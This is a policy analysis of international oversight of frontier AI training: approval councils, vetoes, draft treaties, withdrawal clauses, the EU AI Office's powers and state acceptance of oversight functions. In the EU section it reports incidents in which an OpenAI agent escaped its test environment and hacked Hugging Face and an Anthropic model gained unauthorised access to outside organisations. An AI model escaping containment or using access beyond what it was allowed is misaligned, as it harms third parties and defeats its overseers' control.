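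The argument that restrictions cannot contain open models is strongest for models already released. The developer and its home state still control a model that exists only on the developer's computers. A government that wants a say in who can use that model has to act before the weights are published.

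## International approval of training runs

Training-run approval would let an international body permit, delay or forbid the training of an AI system, whereas most oversight functions give governments information about one. In the scoring table, a version in which the body reads only documents scored (2, 3, 1). The sovereignty cost of an actual scheme depends mainly on who makes the decision and who can override it.

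### From application to enforcement

Suppose a company in California plans a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the United States belongs to a treaty under which an international council approves large runs.

The treaty needs a threshold so that the council does not have to review every university project. The number of operations used in training is easy to estimate in advance but is a poor guide to danger. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold at that level, as in California's law, would have missed these models, while a much lower one would catch many harmless runs. The right to move the threshold is therefore a large part of the council's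 power.

The company then applies, probably through the American government, and describes the run's size, data, methods and security. It also has to offer evidence that the run is safe, which is the hardest step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training. The company could submit tests of smaller models, a forecast, and a promise to stop if certain abilities appear. Better evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved during training. A careful council would therefore approve a run in stages and examine checkpoints along the way, but that would raise the access score from 1 to 3.

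The council also needs a deadline for its decision and a rule for what happens if it misses the deadline. If the default is approval, a divided council cannot stop a run, but if the default is refusal, a member can block one by prolonging the discussion.

A company refused approval would want to appeal. An independent tribunal could correct a biased decision, but this would only move the final decision from one outside body to another. If the American president could override a refusal, the sovereignty cost would fall sharply, but China would have little reason to trust the limit.

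The American government would normally enforce a refusal, and would need a domestic law to make the company obey. If the government itself wanted the run, only other states could enforce the refusal, once compute monitoring had shown that the run was under way.

### Who can say no

The council could decide in several ways. The table assumes that the American government supports the run and that a rival opposes it.

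| Rule | What happens to the run | Who gives up most |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion | It goes ahead | Nobody gives up much |
| Power to delay | It starts late | The state with the leading developer |
| Majority vote | It depends on the other members | States with few friends on the council |
| Veto by any major power over approvals | It stops | Every state that trains frontier models |

An advisory opinion reduces the delegation score to 1, because the council only reports. The other three rules all score 3, although they differ greatly.

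A power to delay might let the council hold a run for 90 days while other governments prepare for the new model or negotiate about it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay that applied only to the American run would cut that lead by three months. If the same delay applied to comparable Chinese runs, the United States would keep most of its lead.

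Giving each member a veto stops far more runs than deciding by majority vote. Suppose the council has five members and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a given run. The run goes ahead about 94% of the time if three votes are enough to approve it, but about 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>) if all five must agree. Real votes would not be independent, since a government would be most likely to object to its main rival's most advanced run.

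A veto could let a major power block decisions to forbid training runs or decisions to permit them. In the UN Security Council, each of the five permanent members can block a decision to act, so the council cannot act against any of them. If an AI council likewise needed every major power's consent to forbid a run, the United States could always protect its own companies and would give up very little. But if permitting a run required every major power's consent, China alone could stop any American run. Negotiators who agreed only that major powers should have a veto would still have to settle the most important question, which is whether the veto applies to forbidding runs or to permitting them.

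### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of nuclear technology to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. A new international authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. A state that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

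The proposal for international ownership came from an earlier report by a committee under Dean Acheson, an American diplomat, and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They reasoned that inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful national plant from a military one. If only the international authority could run such plants, discovering any national plant would itself be a warning. Baruch added the rule about punishment, which Acheson thought would wreck any chance of Soviet agreement.

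Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It expected Western countries to hold a majority in the new authority, whose inspectors and managers would reach deep into the Soviet economy. The American plan would also have required the Soviet Union to abandon its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

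Stalin might well have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it had kept the veto. The order of the steps was at least as serious an obstacle as the voting rule, because the Soviet Union had to stop its nuclear weapons work before the United States gave anything up. A freeze on AI training would put China in a similar position if American companies could keep using the stronger models they already had. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons in 1946, which probably makes an equal bargain easier to design.

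### A treaty that needs two signatures

Several researchers have drafted treaties to limit AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a much more detailed draft. The institute, an American organisation, expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it.

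| Size of the run, in operations | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

These limits are low. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Scher and colleagues chose the limits to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

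A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data, under supervision. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would then each have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or ask for changes, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could later ask for checkpoints and the finished model, and could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. This scheme scores (2, 3, 3), the maximum on all three scales.

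The two-signature rule gives the United States and China a veto over each other's training runs, but gives no other country a veto. A company in Paris that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from the American and Chinese governments, and France could not outvote them. Other governments could join the Executive Council, which runs the treaty, but its only initial members would be the United States and China.

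Stopping a run is harder than refusing to approve one. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so under the draft's wording the United States could block an order to pause an American run that both inspectors had already approved. The technical body's director could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

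The council acts by consensus, so either country could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, which looks like the protection Baruch wanted to abolish. But the draft also lets any member take "protective actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, these include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews such actions but does not have to authorise them first, and members agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. An American president who signed would be accepting that China might lawfully bomb a data centre in Texas. The three scores measure only what outsiders may see and decide, so they do not reflect this exposure to attack.

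Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty, and that the United States would lose its lead under one. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Certifying the regulator

An international scheme can influence training without giving foreign officials a say over individual runs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. Each country's regulator would license and supervise local developers, while the organization would set minimum standards and check whether the regulator enforced them.

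Trade restrictions would pressure countries to comply. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To keep members enforcing these restrictions, the organisation could make such trade laws a condition of certification. A state that was lenient with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate.

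The institutional models are bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Although it cannot give orders to banks, those elsewhere become wary of doing business in the listed countries, which gives the governments there a strong reason to improve their controls.

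In the California example, an American regulator would read the application, examine any checkpoints and decide. The international organisation would see how the regulator worked but would not need the company's code or weights. Its certification decision would still be binding, so the scheme scores about (2, 3, 1), the same as approval on documents. The scheme has a lower sovereignty cost than the 2025 draft because it requires less access. It also has two advantages over approval on documents that the scores do not reflect. A foreign body would judge the American regulatory system every few years rather than each American model, and the United States could ignore an adverse judgement if it was willing to lose trade.

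Countries give up less sovereignty under this arrangement, but the organisation has weaker control. If an American regulator approved a reckless run, the organisation might find out only when it next reviewed the regulator, long after the training had finished. Withdrawing the certificate would then punish the country without removing the model. The threat of withdrawal would also be difficult to carry out against the United States, because other members would have to give up American AI products.

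The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, partly because they expect agreement on military AI to be slower. A government could therefore remove a dangerous project from the scheme by moving it into a defence programme. If the standards required licensing, the United States would not currently meet them.

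### The way out

A government that accepts a limit on training will want to be able to leave the agreement, because it cannot know how dangerous AI will look in five years or whether a country outside the agreement will catch up. Finke examines this problem for an agreement among China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used in training.

The agreement could end because its members decide that AI has become safe enough to raise the cap, or because one of them leaves while the danger remains. Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including START, the Paris Agreement and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none specified the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. Their exit clauses mainly dealt with individual members that wanted to leave.

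Experts could decide when to raise the cap, but they might worry more about rogue AI while a government worried more about unemployment. The government would then be bound by the experts' judgement of which risks matter. Finke therefore recommends that the agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would take effect only if the members accepted them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

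A member could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider started building one, a member that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. With the 12 months' notice in the 2025 draft, the outsider could be eight months ahead.

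But an easy exit would weaken the council's veto. If the council rejected the California company's run, a determined United States could give notice and let the run start four months later. The veto would then work much like a power to delay, though leaving could also damage American trade and reputation. Even the threat to leave could persuade other members to approve a run they thought unsafe. States have left treaties before when a limit became inconvenient. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

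The 2025 draft closes this gap by making withdrawal extremely damaging to the state that leaves. During its year of notice, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. It also remains exposed to protective actions after it leaves. The United States would lose an entire industry by leaving. Withdrawal on these terms would restore very little national sovereignty, although Scher and colleagues present it as an exercise of that sovereignty.

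No notice period satisfies both concerns. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because a country outside the agreement might build frontier AI. Bringing every capable country into the agreement would therefore strengthen the limit more than a better-designed withdrawal clause would.

### What companies have offered

Governments are far from accepting international approval of training runs, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing even by the American government. The closest proposals in late 2026 came from AI companies.

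In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards.

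They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

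Kaplan replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code. A company could therefore stop the earlier stage just short of the limit and spend the rest of its computing power on reinforcement learning.

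Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has grown about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take roughly 23 months under a cap based on perplexity. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training. Perplexity might therefore be useful as one of several measures but would be a weak limit on its own.

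Like the approval procedure, the OpenAI proposal includes a threshold and evidence of safety, but it leaves out the decision on approval and its enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Promises among companies have no sovereignty cost, but they give China no assurance that the American government would hold its companies to them.

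### Whether the power is worth its cost

Approval can prevent a dangerous model from being built, whereas tests and alerts apply only once there is something to test or report. This matters most if a model could escape or do serious harm while still inside the company that trained it, because a rule about release would then come too late. Approval could also let rival governments slow down together, which a government willing to slow down only if its rival did the same cannot arrange alone. Without such an arrangement, caution can mean losing ground. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

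The best argument against international approval is that rivals would judge each other's training runs on evidence too weak to show whether the runs are safe. If nobody can predict what a model will do, an inspector can always find a reason to call a competitor's run unsafe, and nobody can prove the inspector wrong. Mistaken refusals would also be hard to notice, because the medicines or cyber defences that a forbidden model might have produced would never appear.

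As algorithms improve, the council would also have to lower the limit each year. If the computing power required falls threefold annually, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> would have to drop to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years, and 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in three days. Their draft therefore also bans some AI research and has American and Chinese officials interview researchers to verify the ban.

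These objections are strongest against a permanent veto. If the council could only delay a run, a mistaken or self-interested decision would set the developer back a few months, and the home state would keep the final say. A delay would give other countries time to prepare and to argue against the run before the model existed, though it would not stop a government determined to take the risk.

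## Whether states accept functions in order of cost

Oversight functions differ widely in how much authority they take from governments. If governments weigh that loss before accepting a commitment, fewer should accept the functions with a higher sovereignty cost. Many should already have accepted a scientific panel, and none should have accepted international approval of training runs. This prediction assumes that a function's benefits do not rise with its cost, which is doubtful because the functions that would reassure a rival are mostly intrusive.

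A strict test of the claim that states accept functions in order of sovereignty cost can use only the 22 pairs of functions that the scores rank. A state contradicts the claim if it accepts the higher-cost function in a pair but refuses the lower-cost one. In 2026, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and later agreed to an incident channel with China. This does not contradict the claim because the scores do not rank those two functions against each other. The panel involves more delegation, while the channel involves more obligation and access. The American vote shows only that a low sovereignty cost does not guarantee acceptance.

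### The record in December 2026

In the table below, a function is "accepted" if governments already carry it out or have put it into law, and "promised" if they have committed to it but not yet acted. Refusals include votes against a function and policies that rule it out.

| Function and score | Accepted | Promised | Proposed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods (0, 0, 0) | Guidance from the ten-member network of institutes | – | US–China exchange of testing practice; Chinese plan to pool benchmarks | – |
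| Scientific assessment (0, 1, 0) | UN panel, with 117 states in favour | – | – | United States and Paraguay voted against the panel |
| Incident alerts (1, 0, 1) | – | US–China channel; Paris Call, by six countries | Wider sharing of incidents and near misses | – |
| Joint testing (1, 0, 2) | Network exercises; British and American tests of Kimi K3 | – | – | – |
| Declaring chips (2, 1, 1) | – | – | By researchers | – |
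| On-site compute inspection (2, 2, 2) | – | – | By researchers | – |
| Inspectors' access to weights (2, 2, 3) | – | – | By researchers | – |
| Training-run approval (2, 3, 1) | – | – | By researchers | United States rules out licensing even at home |
| EU control of models on its market (2, 3, 3) | 27 EU states | – | – | – |

Leaving the EU aside, governments have accepted or promised exactly the four functions that involve no legal duty. The chance of picking those four from the eight at random is 1 in 70, but that figure overstates the evidence. The table scores alerts and joint testing in the voluntary forms that governments already use, so their low scores partly reflect what states were willing to accept. The other four functions also rely on much the same inspectors and records, so a government that dislikes one will probably dislike them all.

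The "refused" column is nearly empty in the lower rows because governments have not formally proposed these functions to each other. Diplomats rarely propose what they expect others to reject, so the lack of proposals may reflect sovereignty cost, but it may also reflect immature technology or a lack of interest. Immature technology cannot be the whole reason, because no state has accepted a registry of declared chips in an AI agreement, even though a registry needs little new technology and reveals less than an inspection.

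### The EU's AI Office

The European Union is the main counterexample. Article 88 of its AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. A French or German regulator cannot take over a case, and neither government can veto the Commission's decision.

The act entered into force in August 2024, and providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

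| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests from 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it, including source code | None |
| 93 | Require corrections or safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the enforcement powers as a sequence that starts with information requests. Even at this first step, a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

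The arrangement scores (2, 3, 3), the maximum on all three scales. The draft treaty that would put American and Chinese inspectors in every large data centre gets the same score. However, the AI Office has much less control over training. It can have a model taken off the European market, but a company does not need its permission to start a training run.

The AI Office has used its powers cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty providers received requests, and describes one set on safety and another on copyright.

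The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

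Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test, the AI Office may have no authority when a dangerous model first escapes. The office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

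The analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The Commission has so far used only its mildest power, which fits that view, but four months is too short to judge. In any case, the 27 states accepted the sovereignty cost when they passed the law, and no state can take the authority back on its own if the Commission starts to use it.

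### Why 27 states agreed

EU members had given up much of this authority long before there were rules for AI. A majority of them can pass laws that bind the members who objected, and the European Court of Justice can overrule national courts on European law. For decades, the Commission has fined companies that break competition law. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, Commission inspectors can enter nuclear sites in member states to check civilian material. The AI Act therefore extended an existing loss of authority to a new industry, while the United States and China would have to create a common authority from nothing.

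Sovereignty cost still shaped the act. Even in the EU, the world's most integrated group of states, governments kept control of the uses of AI they guard most closely. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security purposes, much as the Euratom Treaty exempts nuclear material meant for defence. If France trained a model solely for its armed forces, the AI Office would have no authority over it.

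Ownership of AI companies mattered too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models they called foundation models, and asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were among the EU's leading developers at the time. The three governments later gave way, and the member states approved the act unanimously in May 2024. This concession was easier than an American one would have been, because no EU government was handing over control of a frontier developer at home. Schwab and colleagues treat Mistral as a borderline case, since its models fall below the threshold in California's law.

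The EU's lack of frontier developers does not fully explain its choice. The other nineteen jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped also lack them, yet none legally requires developers to evaluate their models or lets an international body enforce such a requirement. The EU also has a market of about 450 million fairly rich consumers, which gives foreign companies a strong reason to comply.

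Most of the companies the act affects are foreign. Estonia alone could hardly make OpenAI hand over source code, but the Commission might. By joining, Estonia gave up a legal power it could barely use in exchange for a share in one that companies take seriously. The United States made no commitment, so the act has no sovereignty cost for it in the sense used here, even though American companies must obey the act in Europe.

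Researchers disagree about how far the act's influence reaches beyond the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just supply more paperwork in Europe. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so following the code worldwide would be cheaper than building a separate European version. If the second group is right, the EU may affect American models without American consent, and the US government would have a reason to resist the act even though it ceded no authority by treaty.

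The EU's existing legal order is probably the most important of these explanations. Other governments also regulate mostly foreign developers and keep national security to themselves, but they lack a common legislature, court and enforcement agency to build on. The EU therefore shows that states can delegate a function with a very high sovereignty cost, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States and China could do so soon.

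### A binding treaty with loose terms

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced an AI treaty that combines high obligation with low precision. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States were among the first to sign.

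The convention legally binds the countries that ratify it, but they can choose which laws or other measures to use, as Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* notes. A party must deal with the risks that private companies' AI poses to human rights, for example, but it does not have to apply the convention's rules to those companies directly. It also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

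The convention scores about (2, 0, 1). Its legal duty is as strong as the one in a treaty on data-centre inspections, but its vague wording lowers the sovereignty cost because each government largely decides what the duty requires.

A signature is also a weaker commitment than it looks, because the convention's terms don't bind a signatory until it ratifies. The United States, under President Biden, and the EU both signed in 2024, but in June 2025 the European Commission was still asking member states to approve the next step (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

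The treaty's low sovereignty cost did not attract every government. Schwab and colleagues count eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate the text. None was in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia, so China was absent. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. Many governments may have stayed away because the treaty was largely a European project, regardless of its sovereignty cost.

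### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has attracted a different group of countries to its new World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. China was the first to approve it, and the organisation had 38 founding members by then.

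Membership of an organisation can be legally binding without giving the organisation any power over AI companies. Many signatures on a treaty therefore don't necessarily show that states will accept more international oversight than the rest of the record suggests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent body that will promote cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds wider access to AI technology and services to these aims. Neither account mentions a right to inspect data centres, test models or approve training runs.

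The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and China said it would focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the Global South. To judge its sovereignty cost, governments would need to know whether its standards will bind members, whether it can demand information from companies, how members vote and how quickly they can leave. If it only runs training courses and shares technology, its members will give up almost no sovereignty.

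Technology and training probably explain much of the appeal of international AI initiatives to governments. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. If a government joins to get computing power or training for its engineers, that is little evidence that it would accept oversight.

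The United States has gathered its own partners around growth and supply chains. Its Pax Silica initiative aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and has a non-binding declaration with 24 signatories. At the initiative's summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement on what they called an AI opportunity partnership, according to Tanner and colleagues. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's organisation. Most countries give up so little authority by joining these groupings that their choice between them must depend mainly on trade, technology and diplomacy.

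### The call for a global framework

Speaking in Barbados on 23 November 2026 at the end of a special summit on AI safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. His proposal included independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

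These requests differ greatly in how much sovereignty states would have to give up. Governments can agree on evaluation methods without giving up any authority. Openness about near misses would demand more of them, because governments and companies can now keep most near misses quiet. Verification might require inspectors. "Independent oversight" could mean a panel that publishes reports, which most states have already accepted, or a body with a right to enter data centres, which no state has accepted. A government could therefore welcome Guterres's call and still reject most of what he had in mind.

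The practical obstacles are also large. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to win support for the framework. The UN's dialogue on AI is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, half a year before the deadline. In its own call to action, the Barbados summit mainly asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

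Trump and Xi had stated their positions in Shenzhen four days before Guterres spoke. Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

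Trump's objection would rule out an international council with power over training runs, but not incident alerts or shared test methods, which his administration has accepted or proposed elsewhere. Xi sounded more welcoming, and in July he had also called for shared rules and technical standards. But "coordination" does not require an outside authority, and China has not offered to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. The two leaders disagreed more about the value of global rules than about which functions they were ready to accept.

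### How much sovereignty cost explains

Sovereignty cost best explains why the lower half of the table is empty. The convention shows that states will accept a legal duty if nobody enforces it, and joint testing shows that they will give outsiders access if they can withdraw it. Outside the EU, however, no state has accepted an AI agreement that combines a legal duty with an outside body able to inspect or decide. A lack of technology and of concern about the risks probably contributed, but neither explains why governments have avoided even simple chip declarations.

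Sovereignty cost explains much less about which countries take part in the modest functions. The United States tests models with Britain but not with China, although the formal access could be the same. Rivalry explains the difference, since a Chinese evaluator might learn something that helped a competitor or an enemy. The forum also matters. American officials opposed the UN's panel while they worked in a ten-member network whose agenda they had helped to write, even though joint testing there can give outsiders more access than the panel will ever have.

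The ownership of laboratories is harder to separate from sovereignty cost. The scores ignore it, although a power to recall frontier models takes little sovereignty from Estonia and a great deal from the country where the developers are based. If the scores accounted for this, the EU would look less exceptional, because its members accepted strong powers over an industry that most of them do not have.

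Rivalry can also make states more willing to accept a function with a high sovereignty cost. The United States and China have little reason to inspect data centres in Estonia, but each might accept inspectors at home if that were the only way to learn what the other was training. So far, neither has wanted that information enough to offer the exchange.

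## Whether modest functions lead to intrusive ones

Outside the EU, governments have accepted or promised only the four AI oversight functions that involve no legal duty. Some supporters of stronger oversight see these as a first step, hoping that governments that get used to panels, joint tests and incident alerts will later accept inspectors. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose reaching their treaty on AI training in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

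### The case for starting small

The hope that modest functions will lead to intrusive ones rests on three premises. The first is that modest functions produce something lasting, such as facts that rivals both accept, officials who know how to test a model, and some trust between the rivals. The second is that these make the next function easier to set up or more useful. For instance, an inspectorate could hire those officials, and a government that had accepted the evidence of a danger would see more value in a limit. The third is that governments do not decide that the modest function is enough.

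The political scientist Ernst Haas gave the classic account of such a process, known as spillover, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). In 1951 six countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Haas argued that a common policy for one industry works poorly while each government still controls related matters such as transport and taxes, so governments come under pressure to share control of those too. Companies and unions that benefit from the common authority add to the pressure. The six countries agreed on a common market in 1957, and the EU, which now has an AI Office, eventually grew out of these agreements. Haas later lost confidence in the theory, and in 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*.

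But the High Authority could issue binding decisions and fine companies from the start. European integration began with few members and a narrow subject but strong powers, so its history shows that an intrusive function can spread from one industry to others. It is much weaker evidence that a panel or a hotline will turn into an inspectorate.

A closer model is the framework treaty, in which governments first agree on general aims and regular meetings, then add protocols with specific duties. The 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, whose members are mostly European, later gained eight protocols. The framework makes each protocol easier to negotiate because the meetings, staff and measurements already exist. But a protocol binds only the governments that consent to it. The United States belongs to the convention and signed its 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds,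 but has not ratified that protocol.

### Easy promises and hard ones

States comply with most of their treaties without much threat of punishment. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young concluded that cooperation depends less on enforcement than on management, meaning clearer rules, technical help and open reporting. If they are right, an agreement that starts weak can still progress later.

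*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance is high but disputes the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, so a good record may mean only that they chose easy ones. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler pieces. The paper therefore looks at a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

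Their model has two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its promise. Suppose the treaty is worth *B* to each country per period, cheating brings a one-off gain of *G*, and the victim retaliates by abandoning the treaty for *n* periods. Cheating does not pay if

*G* ≤ *B*(δ + δ<sup>2</sup> + … + δ<sup>*n*</sup>),

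where δ is the value a country places on the next period relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, as in the article, two periods of retaliation deter a gain of up to about 1.85*B*, and permanent retaliation deters a gain of up to 19*B*. As the tariff cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the article's example, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

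A limit on AI training could be harder to sustain than any tariff cut, because if a secret training run gave one country a decisive lead, its rival might be unable to retaliate. Ten institutes can follow the same testing guidance for years without showing whether the United States and China would keep a promise that each had a strong reason to break.

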